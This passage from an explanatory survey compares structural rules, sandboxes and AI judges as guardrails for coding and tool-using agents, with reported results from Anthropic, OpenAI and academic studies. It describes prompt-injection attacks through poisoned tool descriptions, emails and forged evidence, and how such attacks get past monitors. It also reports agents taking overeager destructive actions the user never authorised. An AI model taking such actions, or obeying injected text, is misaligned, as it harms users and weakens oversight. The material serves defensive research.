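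The action check helped even less with a stronger agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It reduced the attack success rate on VitaBench from 36.5% without a defence to 28.0%. Attacks that could still deceive this agent usually got past the check too. PIPES reduced the rate to 2.2%.

PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a restaurant could still lie about its ingredients. The method also needs accurate field descriptions, which Kariyappa and colleagues prepared in advance from the tools' documentation and harmless examples. They tested only attackers who controlled one field or document at a time, and the same Gemma model wrote the attacks and judged the tool results, so a stronger attacker might do better.

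### Keeping the attacker's text away from the judge

Unlike PIPES, which lets a model read hostile text but gives it something trustworthy to compare the text with, Tool-Guard keeps hostile text out of the judge's input. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from Progent's developers, designed Tool-Guard in *Think Twice Before You Act* to defend against attacks through tool descriptions, the short texts an agent reads to learn what each tool does. An attacker who supplies one minor tool can use its description to make the agent misuse another tool, such as one that sends money. The agent reads the descriptions at every step, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool.

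Before each tool call, Tool-Guard uses a language model to check that the call fits the user's request and the actions approved so far, and that its arguments come from the user or from earlier tool results. The model doesn't see any tool descriptions during these checks. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard separates that tool from the others and has the agent plan again with each group on its own. The tool remains available, but descriptions in the other group can no longer influence how the agent uses it.

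The researchers tested several adaptive attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | No defence | Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original poisoned descriptions | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Descriptions aimed at both checks | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Automated search, first method (PAIR) | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Automated search, second method (TAP) | 13.4% | 0.0% |

Tool-Guard performed well, although the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. Judging by the reported percentages, the strongest attack succeeded on about 15 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks without a defence and on two with Tool-Guard. Adding text that argued a call was legitimate had no effect on the checks, as one would expect if they never received that text as input.

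In a separate test with GPT-4o, the checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but agents completed only 55.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 72.2% with separate planning. Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent and took 3.7 times as long.

The attacker in these tests could write only tool descriptions. The check on arguments reads tool results, so an attacker who also controls an email or a web page might make a stolen account number appear to come from a legitimate source, as the planted transaction records did for the payee rule. The false restaurant rating would probably pass too, because the order fits the request and the restaurant's name appears in a tool result.

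The same study shows that Progent's rules depend on trusted tool descriptions. Progent's policy writer uses them to determine what a task needs, and its developers assumed that only outside data could be hostile. The researchers wrote descriptions that influenced the rules produced by the policy writers in Progent and DRIFT. Although the rules were still deterministic, attack success remained fairly high with both defences.

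### Deterministic rules that are easy to fool

Security testing offers a direct comparison of rules and AI judges. Automated testing tools attack a system and then decide from its response whether the attack worked. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, asked whether someone who controls the response could make a tool confirm a weakness that isn't there. Attacks on guardrails usually have the opposite aim, but they raise the same question of whether an attacker can fake the evidence behind a verdict.

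A typical rule, which searches a response for words such as "password", failed once the attacker controlled 2% of the response, or about six characters. The eight AI judges typically failed at 50%, or about 157 characters. Always giving the same verdict for the same input did not protect a guardrail, because the attacker could supply that input.

Rewriting the rule did not solve the problem. Fujiyama and Shamim compared six versions of one check. The two that ignored ordinary sentences and looked for strings shaped like passwords also flagged 66% and 79% of harmless responses. The table shows the results of combining the rule with a panel of six judges or requiring stronger evidence.

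| Method | Real findings confirmed | Faked findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 100% | 97% |
| Panel of AI judges | 55% | 6% |
| Rule or panel, whichever confirms | 100% | 99% |
| Hardened rule | 18% | 0% |

The hardened rule confirms a finding if several independent signs agree, or if the evidence comes through a channel the attacker can't write to, such as a separate check of what the server stored. The rule rejected every faked finding, but it also stopped confirming most of the real ones, because they had only one sign.

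With a third verdict, "escalate", the tool no longer missed any real findings. It confirmed the same 18% of them and sent the rest to a person. It also escalated 97% of the faked findings and none of the unaltered harmless responses. A guardrail that checks where a payee came from could similarly refer payees it can't trace to the user.

Escalation passes the decision to a human reviewer, who can also make mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, an attacker who can submit 25 has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>) of getting at least one through. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an agent under the attacker's control carried out a severe action in 92.6% of runs when its only guardrail was a human reviewer who never tired, and in every run when the reviewer did tire. They propose a fixed limit on requests per run, after which the guardrail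 refuses automatically.

The study of security testing also has limits. Most of its data came from one application, the judges were small open models, and the tool being tested decided which findings were real.

### Whether the attacker can write what the check reads

Fujiyama and Shamim propose a test that a developer can apply by reading a check's code. Let R be 1 if anything the attacker controls reaches the decision, and 0 otherwise. Let K be 1 if the attacker can know what value would produce the desired verdict, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can fake the verdict if

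R × K = 1

A check that looks for a random number generated for each test has R = 1 but K = 0, because the attacker can write in the response but doesn't know the number. The first version of the payee rule had R = 1 and K = 1, since anyone could put a transaction record in an email. If the rule accepts only results from the agent's own lookups, R = 0, as long as the attacker can't write to the account data.

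The researchers used this test to classify 16 checks before attacking them. With the attacker's original powers, 13 predictions were correct. After one wrong prediction, the researchers widened those powers, and with the wider powers all 16 were correct. In a public collection of 10,925 checks, the test was right for 99.9%, and no check that it classed as safe was fooled. Part of this accuracy is guaranteed by definition, because an attacker can't fake evidence that never reaches the decision. The number of words or values that a rule looked for did not reliably predict how easy the rule was to fool.

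The attacker's control over what a check reads also explains much of the pattern in the agent tests. The filters that Nasr and colleagues broke had little information besides the attacker's text, while Tool-Guard's checks never read the poisoned descriptions. PIPES reads hostile text but resisted most attacks because the attacker couldn't change the platform's rating or the description of what the tags were for. A check can therefore read some hostile text safely if its verdict also depends on facts the attacker can't alter.

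Different attackers can control different facts. In the public collection, 585 checks were out of reach of an attacker who controlled only the responses. None were out of reach when the attacker was the system under test, which also receives the test's secret values. For an agent, transaction history is good evidence against a stranger who sends an email, but not against someone who has already received money from the account.

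## Evidence from guardrails in daily use

Tests with prepared attacks show how a guardrail fails when someone tries to get past it. In daily use, most of the actions it checks are harmless, and many of the dangerous ones come from vague requests rather than attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for the guardrails in their coding agents, and outside researchers have since tested both products.

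### Auto mode's error rates by stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's fast first stage and for both stages together. It measured them on three sets of actions: tool calls by its employees' agents, overeager actions from real sessions, and synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
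| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks per 10,000 harmless calls, but lets through about 39 more leaks per 1,000 attempts. A wrong block usually requires only a retry.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that someone refused or flagged, so it may lack the kinds of dangerous action that people tend to overlook.

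In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not asked for a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, but only that one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

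Anthropic considers the 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn all checks off, and arguably a step back for people who read every command carefully. The figures are for a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now uses Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Figures from customers are harder to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But that figure does not separate correct blocks from false alarms. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

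### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a structural limit. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox in which Codex can read files, edit a set folder and run local commands, but has no network access. If a command needs more access, Codex requests permission, and a second agent decides in place of the user. This reviewer reads tool results and the main agent's visible messages, both of which auto mode withholds from its classifier.

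Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found another way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The sandbox settled nearly 93% of the actions without a model's judgement. The reviewer then reduced the number of interruptions from 720 to three.

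The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, though some users may have approved requests without reading them. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected actions that would run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate for injected actions falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, but Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. These rates can't be compared with auto mode's 17%, which comes from real sessions.

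The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses harmful edits inside the permitted folder. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees or to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims.

### Auto mode compared with manual approval

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that auto mode was at least as safe as asking the user. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. The high approval rate could mean that most commands were harmless, so Anthropic paid a research vendor to test whether people notice dangerous ones.

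Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. It gave the same commands to auto mode. The table is based on Anthropic's published counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
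|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The difference is large, but the testers may have been less careful than developers at work because none of their own systems were at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is judging whether a vague remark authorises an action. The experiment did not compare how much harmless work each method blocks.

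It also provides no evidence against structural rules. A person who approves prompts judges whether each action is acceptable, much as an intent check does. A rule that forbade one of these commands would have blocked it as reliably after the fiftieth prompt as after the first. To compare auto mode with structural rules, the vendor would have needed to test a set of rules on the same commands and on the harmless ones around them.

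In its other comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

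These figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Users also choose their mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

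### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier with the added context described earlier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

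The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. The result on unseen attacks is the stronger evidence because it shows that Anthropic had not merely fitted the classifier to the shared examples. But these attacks were fixed in advance, so the test does not show how well the new version would catch attacks that Apollo had revised to evade it. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, where actions are far less malicious.

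Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of indirect prompt injection. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attack goals such as stealing data or committing fraud. It covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Agent | Attack success with checks off | Attack success with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for all three models |
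| Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The Codex figures are better evidence about a guardrail, because many attacks succeeded without one. But the checks-off mode also removes the sandbox, so the test does not separate the sandbox's effect from the reviewer's. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

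Zero successes in 720 attempts does not rule out a small risk. If all the attempts were independent, the true rate of successful attacks on a model could still be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence. If the ten repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would in effect have only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. The attacks were also not adapted to the agents in the test, because Trajectory Labs had developed them against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

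A researcher looking for weaknesses had more success. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an August 2026 report in which Rehberger's attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the set-up. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that a working attack existed.

### Requests that don't state their limits

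The newest independent figures come from tests of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in November. They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user does not mention ownership in the request.

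| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three guardrails blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The results of an earlier test of auto mode are consistent with this. According to Yang and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most out-of-scope actions passed and that many actions that changed something never reached the classifier.

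But the high miss rates reflect missing instructions more than poor judgement. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. A guardrail could still be cautious about targets the user never named, as auto mode's default rules call for, but it could not determine exactly where the limit was.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the guardrails judge the same actions again. One of these limits allowed the agent to delete only files from the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to the "auth" component.

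| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the fall in Codex's false blocks was not statistically significant. Stronger models did not have this effect. With the original requests, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82 of the 84 Codex actions, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna missed 77.

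More context helped only after the limits were stated, because knowing who owns a file doesn't help a judge whose instructions don't say whether ownership matters. In a common test with nine models, adding tool results and facts about each target, such as its owner, left the miss rate about the same, at 59%. Stating the limits reduced it to 9%, and then adding the same facts reduced it to 1%.

These results are a best case because the statements came from the answer key, and users would have to think of the right limits themselves. When they do, the guardrail may have less to catch, since the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions when they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated. A limit on environment, owner and component is also precise enough for a structural rule, if the monitor can look those facts up.

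### Harm inside the code that a command runs

Even when a user's request is clear, the effect of a command can depend on the project it runs in. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a project. The agent proposes the usual cleaning command. In one project, this command deletes only the build files, but in another it also deletes the source code, because a file in each project defines what "clean" does. A guardrail that reads only the request and the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

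Wu and colleagues built a guardrail called Caper that checks a command's effects after running it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container without network access, and records changed files, attempted connections and reads of secret files. A language model compares these effects with the user's task. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

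They tested it on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which a reasonable request can lead to harm, and on 102 tasks in which the harm is hidden in a tool that the command runs. Each of these 102 was paired with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Guardrail | SABER tasks with harm | SABER tasks completed safely | Hidden-harm tasks with harm | Harmless twins blocked |
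|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE, mostly fixed rules | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE checks the form of a command, the paths it uses and where its parts came from, and refers unclear cases to a language model. CARE did about as well as auto mode on SABER. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a deployed intent check and a guardrail built mainly on rules. However, it used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's judge, so the result reflects auto mode's rules and procedure, not the performance of Anthropic's own classifier model.

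The fairest measure of Caper's benefit is the comparison inside Claude Code, where Wu and colleagues replaced only the approval step. Harm fell by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on the hidden-harm tasks. When the model had to predict a command's effects from the files, harm stayed low, at 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it saw the actual effects.

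Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it depends on the network being off during the trial. A malicious tool could also detect the trial and delay its harmful actions. Wu and colleagues did not test such attacks.

### Rules that users write

The structural rules in daily use are often much weaker than those in research systems. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not make clear whether these are shares of those with rules or of all active users, so either about half or nearly all of the people with rules had let the agent run almost anything.

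OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff who used Codex. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and one configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

People wrote these rules to avoid interruptions, so they provide little evidence about rules that a security team designs and tests. They do show how people respond when a guardrail interrupts them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

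Many of the limits that developers want are also hard to express with the available controls. For *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which developers use to give Claude Code instructions in ordinary language. A language model identified 870 security rules in them, of which only about 4% to 16% had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how closely the control had to match. For example, a built-in rule can block a particular command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets or tokens" because it doesn't inspect what a commit contains.

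Two security practitioners checked a sample of the model's labels. The files were not a random sample, and in a separate check, the search for rules found only about two-thirds of them. Yan also excluded controls that need extra code, such as a scanner for secrets, so the remaining rules may not all require a model's judgement.

Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest permissions because they would let dangerous commands run without review. A prohibition that is too broad blocks useful work but never lets a dangerous command through, so Claude Code applies structural deny rules before the classifier and keeps them in force even when the user turns the other checks off.

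The classifier's hard denials can fail like any other judgement, because a model applies them. But consent cannot override them, so they avoid the main cause of auto mode's misses.

Structural deny rules can also fail if they match only the text of a command. Anthropic notes that a rule blocking commands that begin with `git push` misses the same push when an option comes between the two words. For a firmer check, Anthropic recommends a small program that inspects the full command.

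### Judges and sandboxes

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the software developer Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that protection against prompt injection should not rely on AI, because a model's verdicts are "non-deterministic by nature". He preferred a sandbox that uses fixed rules to limit access to files and the network.

Claude Code's classifier can give different verdicts on the same action. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to it on three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. But a deterministic check can also be easy to fool, as the tests of security scanners showed. A sandbox's more important advantage is that its limits apply to any code a command runs, even if no judge has read that code.

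Willison's example was a default exception in auto mode that lets the agent install packages a project already lists. If the project does not specify exact versions, the agent might install a new release that an attacker has tampered with. The install command looks normal, so nothing in it would lead the classifier to block it. A sandbox with no access to secrets or the network would limit what the package could steal.

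Package installation is hard to sandbox because it usually requires network access. Anthropic says sandboxes in general are safe but need a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with such limits leads users to switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's protection completely.

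After the August results, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that it had allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. The hidden-harm tests by Wu and colleagues support that concern.

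Codex already combines a sandbox with a judge, and Claude Code can now do so for network access. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network connection. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews both the command and the list. If the classifier approves, the sandbox allows connections to those hosts for that command only. The classifier might wrongly approve a host, but Claude Code checks every connection against the list, including connections made by code the classifier never read.

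## When cheap structural rules are worth having

Claude Code and Codex both use fixed limits to decide many actions before a model judges the rest. Adding rules to a judge makes an agent safer only if the rules catch some harmful actions that the judge misses. Rules can also save time, but someone has to write them, and they can block useful actions.

### Whether rules and judges miss the same actions

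If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they always miss the same ones. Chenglin Yang, who also developed AgentTrust, measured how much the errors of real checks overlap in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). Yang ran 174 text patterns and four language model judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) on 1,119 actions, 560 of them labelled as ones a guardrail should block. The judges saw only the proposed action, so they could assess whether it was dangerous but not whether the user had asked for it.

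| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

To compare pairs with different error rates, Yang converts the combined miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

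P is the share of dangerous actions that both checks miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The value of n is 2 for two independent checks and 1 for two checks that have equal miss rates and always fail together. Pairing the patterns with Opus gives n = 2.06, while pairing Haiku with Opus gives n = 1.32.

The figures above count an escalation to a person as a catch. When Yang counted escalations as misses, each pair of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, and the patterns paired with any one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. A judge from a different company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models overlapped with one another. Counted the same way, any three of the four judges together missed 19 to 32 dangerous actions. The patterns caught 17 to 28 of these, while the remaining judge caught at most 13.

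These results do not prove that the errors are independent. The patterns and a judge rarely missed the same action, so the estimates are imprecise, and Yang's formal tests for independence were inconclusive. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team's collection, the patterns missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The misses overlapped more on these scripts, about halfway between independence and full overlap. The attacks also did not adapt to the checks, so the results do not show how well the checks would work against an attacker who targets both.

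Independent errors are of limited use if one of the checks is weak. The 1,119 actions come from three collections by the AgentTrust project. The patterns missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two collections that developers had used to tune or patch them. In the third, which covers areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages, they missed 52.9% (46 of 87). Even if its errors are independent of the judge's, a rule set with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses.

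Yang added a set of patterns for cloud systems, which cut the patterns' overall miss rate by a fifth. But every group of three judges already caught the additional dangerous actions these patterns caught, so combining the patterns with the judges was no safer than before. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed. A developer who already has a judge should therefore choose rules that catch what the judge misses, rather than rules that catch the most attacks on their own.

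*AgentTrust* gives a reason the extra patterns helped so little. The same command can read a stored password for debugging or for theft, so a pattern that blocks one use also blocks the other. The cloud patterns raised accuracy on the third collection from 48% to 56%, but left it unchanged for attacks on databases and software packages. This limit applies to rules that check only a command's text. A provenance rule or a record of earlier actions might distinguish the two uses.

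### Rules against ordinary mistakes

Rules can also catch mistakes when nobody is attacking the agent. *LEANGUARD*, from November 2026, tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask agents to change orders, flights and phone plans. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks without a guardrail and with two versions of the guardrail. The guardrail stopped 1,702 tool calls.

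| Reason for stopping the call | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | 572 | Changing an order before the customer confirms |
| Invalid call | 551 | Using a tool that only the customer has |
| Wrong order | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer |
| Prohibited by company policy | 313 | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket |
| Wrong state | 157 | Requesting payment of a bill that is not overdue |

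Some calls fall into more than one category, and 72 were technical faults. Many of the stopped calls would have done no harm. In a replay of the runs without a guardrail, none of the 312 invalid calls took effect. At least 33 forbidden calls changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2.0%). The true number could be higher, because the replay could not check whether the customer had agreed.

Seventeen of those 33 calls broke a rule about the order of actions. AgentDojo's recordings could hardly test such rules because they contain no approvals. A customer-service agent, however, has to identify the customer, look up the record and get consent before it acts, so the rules had real mistakes to catch.

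After blocking a call, one version of the guardrail reported to the agent only that the call had not run. The other named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | No guardrail | Block without a reason | Block with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

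Blocking calls without giving a reason significantly reduced task completion. When blocks came with feedback, completion fell by 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Feedback helped agents meet the missing requirement and repeat fewer blocked calls, but the increase in completed tasks over blocking without feedback was not statistically significant.

Feedback can help only when the agent can fix the denied call. In 298 of the 1,613 policy denials, the call needed an earlier step, and in 185 it needed the customer's approval. In another 344, the agent should have made no call at all, because it had already done the action or company policy ruled it out.

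Completion with feedback fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail tasks but rose by about 2.5 points in both airline and telecom tasks. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, so it may have caused part of the drop. The benefit of a guardrail may shrink as models improve. Without one, a forbidden call took effect in 3.6% of the smallest model's runs and 1.1% of the largest model's.

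### What a rule saves when dangerous calls are rare

In normal use, dangerous calls are much rarer than in these tests. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed why this makes the false-positive rate so important. If p is the share of calls that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous calls a check blocks, and f its false-positive rate, then the share of blocks that are correct is:

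pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Axelsson imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. At one in 1,000, only 2% are. Axelsson expected operators to ignore the alarms in that case, and cited studies of industrial plants which suggest that people lose faith in a device well before its alarms become that unreliable.

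The table assumes an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them dangerous. The rules in it are invented, but the error rates for auto mode are those Anthropic published. Both stages together have 0.4% false positives and 17% misses, and the fast stage alone has 8.5% false positives and 6.6% misses.

| Set-up | Calls the judge reads | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
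| Both stages | 10,000 | 40 | 8.3 |
| Fast stage alone | 10,000 | 849 | 9.3 |
| Rule clears 90% of harmless calls, then both stages | 1,009 | 4 | 8.3 |
| The same rule, but it also clears one dangerous call | 1,008 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Rule clears 90% of harmless calls, then fast stage alone | 1,009 | 85 | 9.3 |
| Rule denies three dangerous and five harmless calls, then both stages | 9,992 | 45 | 8.8 |

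About one block in six is correct with both stages, compared with about one in 92 with the fast stage alone. The difference matters most if each block interrupts a person instead of just making the agent retry.

A rule that clears harmless calls leaves the judge with about 9,000 fewer calls to check. That reduction is realistic, since Codex's sandbox settles nearly 93% of actions in OpenAI's illustration. The rule also makes a stricter judge practical, because the fast stage now blocks 85 harmless calls instead of 849. But the judge doesn't check the calls that the rule clears, so if the rule clears one dangerous call in ten, the share of dangerous calls that get through rises from 17% to about 25%.

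The reduction from 40 wrong blocks to four assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on any harmless call. But the rule would probably clear the easy calls, such as file searches, which the judge rarely blocks anyway. If all 40 mistakes are on harder calls, the rule saves time but prevents none of the mistakes.

A rule that denies calls stops fewer additional dangerous calls than it catches, because the judge would have blocked some of them anyway. The judge would have blocked about 2.5 of the three dangerous calls in the last row, so the rule stops only 0.5 more, while wrongly blocking about five extra calls. The gain is larger if the judge tends to miss the calls the rule catches, and zero if the judge never misses them, as with Yang's cloud patterns.

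*AgentTrust* shows that how a developer combines rules with checks on intent can matter as much as which checks they use. On 630 actions, its rules alone missed 6.1% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless ones. Adding a judge that could raise an alarm only when it was confident cut the misses to 0.9% without causing more false alarms. In an earlier version of the system, a judge that judged every action had increased the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%.

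### What rules and judges cost

Structural checks are usually fast. Sequeira and Iqbal measured less than 10 milliseconds per run for the structural part of Agent-Sentry, compared with 1.2 seconds for each call to the judge. The time saved depends on how many cases the structural part can decide without the judge. Replacing the decision trees with handwritten tests raised the share of decisions that needed the judge from 3.1% to 31.0%.

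Cost alone is a weak reason to prefer a rule, though, because a judge can be cheap. *Think Before You Act* (2026) compares models that answer specific questions about an airline agent's proposed changes. GPT-4.1 cost about 2.3 cents per task, while a small model made for such decisions cost 0.03 cents. In one comparison, agents completed 67.3% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 66.0% with the small model. In long sessions, developers can also save money by sending the judge only the new part and a summary of its previous verdict, as *AgentTrust* describes.

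Writing the policy often takes more effort than running it. The three τ²-bench policies in *LEANGUARD* contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of code. A language model drafted them, and people reviewed and corrected them. A second benchmark needed reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. When a developer adds a tool or changes what one does, someone has to update these descriptions. Otherwise, the guardrail will block harmless calls or allow dangerous ones.

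Judges need upkeep too. A developer has to keep retesting a judge because its verdicts can change when the provider changes the model or the developer runs it differently. A fixed rule changes only when someone edits it. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of 112 batches, and in most cases the only warning was a field in the log. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly blocked six of 379 harmless actions in one collection of verdicts and 76 in another, collected under the same recorded version but different conditions.

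Some structural systems take a lot of computation because a model writes their policies. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, model-written policies made Progent need about 15 times as many model calls. In Sequeira and Iqbal's tests, Progent used one fixed policy per agent, and an average run took 4.3 seconds, about the same as with Agent-Sentry. An average run with CaMeL took 26.6 seconds.

A fixed policy saves those calls but can block a lot of harmless work, as the replays showed. A model-written policy can also fit badly. On τ²-bench, Progent with a 27-billion-parameter model reduced task completion from 72.7% to 66.9%. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of runs, compared with 2.0% without a guardrail, a difference that could be due to chance.

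### Conditions for using a rule

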